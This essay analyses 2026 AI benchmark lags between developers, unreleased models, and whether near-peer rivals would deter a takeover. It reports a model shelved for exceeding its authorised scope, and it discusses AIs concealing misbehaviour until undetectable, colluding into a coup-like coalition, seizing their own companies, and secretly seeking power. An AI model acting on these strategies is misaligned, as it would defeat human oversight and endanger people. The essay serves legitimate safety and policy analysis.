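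The lead has kept changing since then. In September GPT-6 Astra regained it for OpenAI with a score of 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By the start of November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was ahead, at least on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that it passed Gemini 4 Carbon on that index. OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at about 174 on Epoch's index, tied for first place.

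The score on Epoch's index rose from 166 to 174 in eleven weeks, nearly three times the usual pace of 14 points a year. Some of the jump may come from Epoch's refitting of the index rather than from the models.

The overall leader also may not lead at the skill that matters. In September, Fable 5.1 trailed GPT-6 Astra by two points overall but led it by 167 to 164 on software engineering, a margin equal to about two and a half months of progress. Astra set a record in mathematics that month. Fable 5.2 beat Google's and OpenAI's models on a coding test but trailed Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of business workflows, according to Anthropic's own results, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

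### How far behind each company is

The lag formula works for closed followers too. The next table lists each company's best model in Epoch's May 2026 table and how long before its release another model had reached the same score. The last column gives the lag for the same models, calculated with the September scores.

| Company | Best model in May 2026 | Release | Score in May | Lag, May scores | Lag, September scores |
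|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159.4 | none | none |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 156.6 | none | 2.3 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 156.2 | 1.8 months | 2.3 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April | 155.1 | 2.0 months | 4.6 months |

On the May scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model for two weeks, until OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro never led on the September scores, so the list of past leaders depends on the edition of the scores.

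Meta's lag more than doubled without any change to its model. Epoch AI warns that refitting may shift old scores slightly, but Muse Spark lost 2.5 points, or about two months of progress. Meta looked about two months behind in the May table, but four or five months now seems closer.

xAI, Elon Musk's company, was further back. Its Grok 4.5 scored 153.9 when it came out on 8 July 2026. The first model to reach that level was OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, so Grok 4.5 was 6.9 months behind. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 a day later with almost the same score and the same lag. xAI had been about three months behind with Grok 4 a year earlier, and again with Grok 4.20 in February.

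Gemini 3.1 Pro was still Google's highest-scoring model in late July, when Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash with a slightly lower score. By 21 July, 7.3 months had passed since a rival first reached Google's best score. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, released on 16 July, scored 157.3 points, more than any model Google, Meta or xAI had released by then, and its lag was 4.4 months. So for part of that summer, the developer closest to OpenAI and Anthropic on this index was a Chinese company that released its model's weights. Other rankings give a different order. In early September, Meta ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, though Artificial Analysis had just revised its tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

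Google looked seven months behind in July but had a model at or near the top by the beginning of November. Its researchers presumably did much of the work on Gemini 4 before or during the months when its public results were not improving.

### Models that exist before their release

The estimates of the lag are based on the public frontier, but a developer's own staff can use a model before its release. During that time the company tests the model, adds safeguards and prepares to serve it to customers.

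The delay is hard to measure, because outsiders rarely learn when a model was finished. They can sometimes establish a date by which it must have existed, which gives a minimum:

| Model | Existed by | Release | Minimum delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | selected organisations only | over two months before Claude Fable 5 |
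| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | from 3 September 2026 | 27 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | never | 50 days before GPT-6.2 Astra |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 15 days |

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Epoch AI reports that some of the selected defenders were already using the model when Anthropic announced it in April. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Epoch's list of record holders omits Mythos Preview. In mid-April, Anthropic's best public model was therefore about two months behind OpenAI's, although Anthropic also had a stronger model that was not public.

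OpenAI's staff worked with GPT-6 Astra before customers could. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI began a limited release on 3 September, and the version most people can use refuses advanced cyber requests.

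OpenAI shelved the unreleased GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it. A lag calculated from release dates leaves out GPT-6.1 Astra, although OpenAI had built it.

A developer can also publish a model's results before releasing the model. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). It is unclear which model wrote them, but it may have shared a base with GPT-6.2 Astra, since OpenAI says its breakthroughs in mathematics began with a model at about that level. If so, OpenAI had the capability at least six weeks before its customers did.

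Some restrictions are permanent, and for cyber capabilities in particular, the best existing model is not on public sale. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, and that only organisations Anthropic has verified can use it. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. PYMNTS reports that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing.

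### Adding the unseen lead

Holding a model back changes the real lag in a simple way:

true lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay.

Here each delay is the time between a company having a model and releasing it. Suppose that a leader finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 April. A follower releases an equally good model on 1 June, so the public lag is two months. The true lag depends on when the follower finished:

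| Follower finished its model on | Follower's delay | True lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | none | 5 months |
| 1 May | 1 month | 4 months |
| 1 March | 3 months | 2 months |
| 1 December | 6 months | −1 month: the follower was first |

If two companies hold models back for equally long, the lag between their public releases is correct. Only a difference in delays changes it, so evidence that a leader holds its models back for three months doesn't by itself mean that its lead is three months longer than it looks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all test their models before release, and their delays probably largely cancel. Open developers may have less reason to delay, since they don't need to prepare a service before publishing weights. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead over China based on a judgment of this kind.

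The formula assumes that delays stay the same. A leader that planned to act alone would have a reason to delay longer, which would make the past record of two weeks to four months a poor guide. Each month of delay would add a month to the true lag, or more if followers also lost a model to learn from, even as the public lag shrank.

A short public lag is also least reassuring when the frontier is moving fast. A three-month delay hid about three and a half points of progress at the index's usual rate, but would hide nearly ten at the pace of September to November 2026, if that pace was real.

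### What outsiders can detect

Some unreleased models leave traces. GPT-6.2 Astra appeared in a user's billing records about two weeks before its launch and accounted for 19.8% of that user's usage, according to *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The same article reports that people had found the name Claude Mythos 5.5 in Anthropic's published code. A week later Anthropic released version 5.2, so a name in a file is weak evidence of what a company has or when it will ship. Leaks of this kind also tend to come when a company is already preparing a release, so they would not reveal a model it did not plan to release.

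Mythos Preview left a larger trace. Epoch AI found that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model. But Anthropic had announced the model two months earlier, and the vulnerabilities became visible because defenders reported them, which someone using a secret model to collect flaws for an attack would not do.

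Outside evaluators can know more. Hindustan Times reports that the British AISI and METR tested Fable 5.2 before its release. Evaluators see only the models a company chooses to show them, and agreements with the company may limit what they can publish.

The most direct evidence comes from a company's own disclosure. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist published an internal measure of its models, and acknowledged that it would show competitors where OpenAI stood. A base model, before any later training, predicts the next token of a text. Its *log-perplexity* is its average surprise at the tokens that actually come next:

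log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th of N tokens. Lower is better. A score of 0.76 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 47% on (geometric) average.

Parekh reads OpenAI's chart as showing scores (lower is better) of about 0.87 for GPT-5.3 Codex, 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model. OpenAI published the chart on 22 November, five days after it released GPT-6.2 Astra, so its newest product was already behind its best internal model. Its released models improved by 0.11 between February and November, or about 0.012 a month. At that rate, the unreleased model was about two and a half months ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

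thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft responded by testing its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission, and scored 0.819. The two companies use the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so their scores can be compared, which is rare between companies. MAI-2 Base is roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July. Its score is 0.059 worse than GPT-6.2 Astra's and 0.089 worse than that of OpenAI's unreleased model, so including the unreleased model widens the gap by about 50%. Microsoft may also have an unreleased model.

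Log-perplexity is a poor measure of capability because it covers only the base model and leaves out the later training that made reasoning models possible. OpenAI's scores barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, thezvi notes, while Epoch's index rose by 27 points. The unreleased model's advantage of 0.03 could therefore mean a small gain or an important new ability. thezvi also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI progress, suspects that part of the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Outsiders cannot check the figures, since OpenAI holds both the models and the test set.

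Anthropic had not published comparable numbers by late November. It had just sold shares to the public, and thezvi thinks securities law may have made disclosure difficult until at least 14 December. Outsiders could therefore tell that the two companies' released models were tied and that OpenAI had a better unreleased model, but not whether Anthropic had one too.

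## What the measured lags imply about near-peers when a leader might act

An old argument holds that if several AI developers have nearly the same capabilities, none of them could seize control of a country or the world, because the others would stop it. A *near-peer* is a rival close enough to the leader in capability and resources to stop it. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in a 2007 talk, which a reader transcribed for KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Omohundro thought that humans would probably be too slow to monitor advanced AIs, but that AIs could monitor one another if each had an interest in stopping any that broke the law.

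The argument has four premises:

1. At least one rival is close to the leader in capability.
2. That rival has enough compute to put its capability to use.
3. It will still be close at the moment when the leader could act.
4. It would notice what the leader was doing and resist.

The measured lags and chip estimates are evidence of how close rivals were in capability and compute. Both describe the past, but a takeover would happen later, perhaps during much faster progress. Benchmarks also don't measure whether a rival would resist.

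### Why smooth progress might produce close rivals

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the best-known reason to expect close rivals in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He expects AI to improve continuously, so a slightly worse system should exist before any overwhelmingly powerful one, and should already have transformed the economy and given its owners almost as much military power. He also argues that if a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train a weaker AI and make enormous profits for six months.

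Smooth progress alone doesn't mean that a rival has the slightly worse AI, since it could be the leader's own previous model. In eight of the 17 changes at the top of Epoch's index, one OpenAI model replaced another. The case for expecting near-peers therefore depends on the commercial incentive to compete. The record since 2024 fits that fairly well, because potential profits have drawn in several well-funded companies.

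Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He originally gave a 30% chance that takeoff would be fast instead, and a later comment, apparently his, in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* raises that to 40–50%. This definition is about economic growth, so it gives little direct information about how far apart companies would be.

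In a published 2021 exchange with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered the essay passage by passage. His main objection is that a system with 95% of the ingredients need not have 95% of the effect, or even 10%. Chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. In a nuclear pile, the chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 successors on average, and keeps growing if each produces 1.001. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to concealment. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has a reason to wait to act until it can hide everything. A rival slightly behind could therefore fall short of a threshold the leader has crossed.

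The cyber tests partly support both men's views. Kimi K3 reached the hardest level of exploit on none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models reached it on about half. This is the kind of threshold Yudkowsky has in mind. But a month later GLM-5.3 was building complete exploits about as often as Claude Mythos Preview, which was then four months old. So followers can lack an important capability entirely and then acquire it within months. Whether that is soon enough depends on what the leader could do in the meantime.

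### Converting months into capability

As with the cyber lag, what a given number of months means depends on how fast the frontier is moving. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles at a steady rate, then

capability ratio = 2^(lag / doubling time).

The ratio is the length of the longest task the leader's model can complete divided by the length of the longest task the follower's can. With a doubling time of four months, a follower six months behind is one and a half doublings behind, so the ratio is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If the leader's model can complete tasks that take a human expert up to 28 hours, the follower's can complete tasks that take up to ten. With a doubling time of one month, a six-month lag is six doublings, and the ratio is 64.

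| Lag | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 | 64 |
| 9 months | 2.2 | 4.8 | 23 | 512 |
| 13 months | 3.1 | 9.5 | 91 | 8,192 |

The two left-hand columns are close to AISI's estimates for cyber tasks, which were first about eight months and later 4.7. The other two are hypothetical. The table shows how sensitive the ratio is to the pace of progress, but it is not a forecast of that pace. It also doesn't show how large a lead must be to become decisive. Nobody knows whether a model that can do a 28-hour job would reliably defeat one that can do a ten-hour job at anything that matters in a struggle for control. The answer probably varies by task, for example between breaking into networks and persuading officials.

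A ratio of 64 also requires six months of monthly doublings. If progress is speeding up, and the leader's last three doublings took three months, two months and one month, a follower six months behind is three doublings behind. The ratio is then 8, even though the leader has just reached the monthly pace.

### Whether a lead in months would last

The formula treats the lag as fixed while progress speeds up. Bostrom and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo have both argued about whether that is realistic.

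Bostrom uses *decisive strategic advantage* to mean technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. In his account, the importance of the gap between projects depends on how long the leader takes to get from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. If the gap is longer, the leader completes that transition before any other project begins it. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a reader's summary of the chapter, he thinks a lead of months in strong superintelligence could be enough to deal with every potential competitor. He also thinks the leading project may gain a decisive advantage even if the takeoff is not fast.

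His reason is a feedback loop, which the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6* describes. After a point Bostrom calls the *crossover*, the AI itself does most of the work of improving the AI, and improvement speeds up because smarter systems are better at this work. KatjaGrace, who wrote the summary, calls the case for a relatively fast takeoff one of the book's most controversial and doubts that it holds. KatjaGrace also argues that before the crossover, most of the leader's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. A leader would therefore struggle to pull away until its own AI did most of its research. Epoch AI's April 2026 assessment suggests that the leaders had not yet reached that point.

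Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a lead could give a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) even in a slow takeoff. His later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* restates the argument and then withdraws part of it. The argument assumes a slow takeoff that resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thinks that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during or after the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the lead required shrinks to between 0.3 and 3 years. Companies often have technological leads of that size, so one of them might keep its lead for the few years it would need.

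He came to think that the last step was wrong because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project has 90 ideas that its nearest rival lacks. If the rival discovers 30 ideas a year, it is three years behind. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the rival discovers 300 a year, and the same 90 ideas give a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the project then has to hoard ten times as many ideas.

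Kokotajlo compares the projects to cars accelerating onto a motorway. Two identical cars that enter the ramp three seconds apart are still three seconds apart at full speed, though the distance between them has grown. But if a strong wind behind both cars provides 90% of the acceleration, the gap in seconds shrinks a lot. The wind stands for discoveries everyone can use.

The source of a speed-up determines which row of the conversion table a follower ends up in. Suppose a follower is six months behind when the doubling time is four months, and the doubling time then falls to one month and stays there. If each company's speed comes from its own models, the follower stays six months behind and the ratio climbs from 2.8 to 64. If the speed comes from shared methods and tools, the follower stays one and a half doublings behind, so the ratio remains 2.8 and the lag falls to about six weeks.

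The lags measured in 2025 and 2026 mostly show how far followers trail when they can learn from the leaders. Followers would learn much less if a leader used an unreleased model to improve its successor and published nothing. Kokotajlo also expects leaks and spying to speed up less than the technology does, which would make ideas easier to hoard than in past accelerations. He concludes that a decisive advantage is unlikely if progress is widely distributed, but that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff would probably have enough to gain one. Nobody has measured what share the leading companies have now, but a share that large is plausible because only a few companies can train frontier models.

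Christiano and Kokotajlo were also talking about different kinds of takeover. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and win a war handily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. He doubted that a company could do the same. In 2014 he noted that even if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times more productive, it would have only a modest fraction of the world's output. He thought a firm that became economically dominant was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with stealing everyone else's. Those numbers are out of date, since a company that spends $100 billion a year needs only a hundredfold rise to reach the same size. Kokotajlo answers that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company taking over the American government by lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery",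 probably after its own AIs have taken over the company.

The most discussed historical case is the atomic bomb. The United States tested one in July 1945 and the Soviet Union in August 1949, so for four years the leader had no near-peer in the technology, yet it did not take over the world. Participants in the 2014 discussion disagreed about why. One thought the United States could have dominated if it had attacked Soviet cities early and kept building bombs. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. A third suggested that human leaders would refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of destruction, but that an AI might accept it. A single case can't settle the question, but the United States held back while no rival had the bomb, so a follower's army, territory and allies may matter as much as its lag.

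### Three groups of rivals

The rivals that people have in mind differ so much that the premises have to be checked for each group.

| Rivals | Lag behind the public frontier in 2026 | Compute | What could widen the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other closed American developers | From nothing to about two months for the nearest, up to seven for the rest | Similar to the leader's in the best cases | The leader withholds a model or automates its research first |
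| Leading Chinese developers | About six to nine months | About a sixteenth of the leading American companies' | They lose access to the leaders' models and chips |
| People running downloaded weights | Months, and more on a single machine | Very little each | Developers stop publishing strong weights |

**Other closed American developers** are the best candidates for near-peers. In early 2025 Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could make frontier or near-frontier models, and that China now had one company that could. But in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had no close American rivals on Epoch's index except each other. Such periods don't show up in an average lag, and a leader could choose to act during one.

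OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have the compute to run the models they build, and a rival that noticed a threat could move chips from serving customers to defending itself. OpenAI and Anthropic are more exposed than Google because they rent much of their compute, and a hostile actor with influence over the data centres' owners might be able to cut them off.

How close near-peers will be in the future is harder to judge, because a leader can withhold its best model. It can also lobby for regulations that keep competitors out, which Kokotajlo lists among the ways big companies protect a lead. These companies all answer to the same government, which could order the near-peers to stand down or cooperate with the leader.

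Leading Chinese developers do not have that weakness, since the US government cannot give them orders. A lag of six to nine months puts them behind by a factor of about 2.8 to 4.8 at a four-month doubling time. The gap may be smaller in the skills that matter most. In ChinaTalk's view, China is closest to the United States in coding by AI agents, which is useful for both automating AI research and building exploits.

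Compute is the weaker part of the near-peer case, since a sixteenth of the chips can run only a sixteenth as many copies of a model. If a leader stopped releasing models while it prepared, the lag would also start to grow towards the 13 or 14 months that ChinaTalk estimates for a China unable to follow. China could still resist with its large army and nuclear weapons, regardless of its models' benchmark scores, and its government might act on suspicion alone. That is a reason to doubt that a leader could simply take over, but it is separate from the near-peer argument, which relies on rivals having similar AI.

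**People running downloaded weights** are the most numerous rivals and individually the weakest. Most of them would have to use a model small enough to run on one gaming graphics card, and in August 2025 the best such models were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier.

Running many copies makes up for some of this. A million owners running one copy each would have as many copies as a large company, though of a weaker model, and no company could switch them off. They would do best at work that divides into many small jobs, such as checking their own software for flaws. They would do much worse at long operations where every step has to succeed, because extra copies help little when no copy can get through the hardest step. They would also have to agree on what to do. The leader can also download the same weights, look for weaknesses and practise against the model beforehand, which it cannot do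 with a closed rival's model.

Private owners also depend on a handful of companies, most of them Chinese, to stay within months of the frontier. If those companies stopped publishing model weights, because of a law or to protect their revenue, everyone else would be left with the last release.

### Near-peers that do not resist

A rival can resist only if it knows something is happening. A leader with bad intentions would hide more than companies already do when they hold a model back before release. Yudkowsky's point about concealment implies that an AI that expected rivals to catch it misbehaving would have a reason to behave well until it stopped expecting that, so a long peaceful period would be weak evidence that the rivals were deterring it. The takeover by lobbying and influence that Kokotajlo describes might look like ordinary politics to a competitor until late in the process.

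Rivals that do notice may have the same faults as the leader. This matters most if the threat is an AI that its developer no longer controls. Developers train their models in similar ways, and some followers train directly on a leader's outputs. If the leader's method produces a model that secretly seeks power, a follower that copied the method may have produced one as well. The quickest way to become a near-peer is to imitate the leader, so the closest rivals may also be the most likely to share its flaws. None of the lag estimates measures how often models inherit such flaws from one another.

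In that case the AIs might cooperate with each other. In the discussion of his review, Kokotajlo describes AI systems that decide the time has come to defect and "join together into a new coalition", as in a coup. Having more near-peers would then add conspirators rather than enforcers. Omohundro's proposal assumed instead that each AI would want the rules enforced. Both are guesses about the motives of systems that do not exist yet, and neither can be inferred from a measure of capability.

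Human rivals may join the leader too. The Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru, in which a few hundred men defeated empires of millions, comes up several times in the 2014 discussion. One participant objects that large numbers of local rebels joined the Spanish, wrongly expecting to keep a privileged position afterwards. Kokotajlo replies that an AI would have such help as well, and that its takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. A company two months behind that expected to lose might likewise prefer a deal with the leader to a fight.

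Near-peers can still give a leader a reason to hesitate if it cannot be sure that they are unaware of its actions or consent to them. A larger number of capable rivals makes it less likely that all of them are unaware, compromised or bought. But that benefit depends on the rivals being different from one another, which a count of companies within two months of the frontier does not measure.

### How far ahead is far enough to slow down

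A short lag supports the near-peer argument, but in the late 2026 debate about slowing AI development, people treat it as a problem for an American government or company that wants time for safety work, because a rival could overtake during the delay.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, Amodei argues, as quoted by Qian, that American companies' lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, limits how much democracies can slow down. If democracies slow by more than that lead, he writes, Chinese projects that have not slowed "will pull ahead". He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible.

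A simple model shows how much time a lead buys. Measure each side's speed as a fraction of the normal pace of the frontier:

months until the lead is gone = lead / (follower's speed − leader's speed).

If a leader with a seven-month lead stops completely and the follower continues at full speed, the lead is gone in seven months. If the leader slows to half speed instead, the lead lasts 14 months. If the follower also slows to three-quarters of its normal speed, because it has fewer new models to learn from, the lead lasts 28 months. The three-quarters figure is only an illustration, and nobody has a good estimate of the true one. Amodei's limit is therefore right only if the followers do not slow down too. ChinaTalk argues that they would, and concludes that the United States could probably regulate without an agreement with China.

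For a single company, the lead that matters is over its American competitors, and it is often a month or less. If the company slows to half speed while they keep their pace, a one-month lead lasts two months. So a company that wants to slow down needs its American rivals to slow down too, whatever China does.

Most safety rules would shorten the lead far less than a slowdown would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in late 2025 that the rules then under discussion would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. If that means losing 2% of American compute, the lead would shrink by about three days, based on the Institute for Progress's conversion between compute and time.

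Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI development at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer. She infers from current policies that the working answer is "the larger, the better". Without a target, people can call any lead too small to allow regulation. She thinks the question remains open more because of anxiety than evidence, since people mistake China's ambitions and resources for achievements.

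Qian's examples are fairly persuasive. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, which weakens the claim that China gains talent from researchers going home. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but almost two-thirds of its consumption is industrial. Its advantage in data is doubtful because Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers. Qian judges that talent and electricity matter little over the period of a slowdown.

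A target in months would be hard to set even without the anxiety, because it would have to change with the pace of progress. A six-month lead might be a comfortable margin while capabilities double every four months, but we would learn very little about the margin from it if they began to double every month.

Anthropic has come closest to naming a number. In the more favourable of its two scenarios for 2028, the United States closes the loopholes in its chip controls, cracks down on distillation and promotes American AI abroad, and as a result leads by 12 to 24 months in model intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*. If the leader then slowed to half speed and the followers did not slow, that lead would last two to four years.

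It would also largely remove Chinese developers as near-peers. At a four-month doubling time, a lag of 12 to 24 months is a factor of 8 to 64. Policies that give American companies room to slow down would leave mostly the other American companies to check any one of them. These companies share a government and many suppliers, and the record of July 2026 suggests that sometimes only two of them are near-peers.
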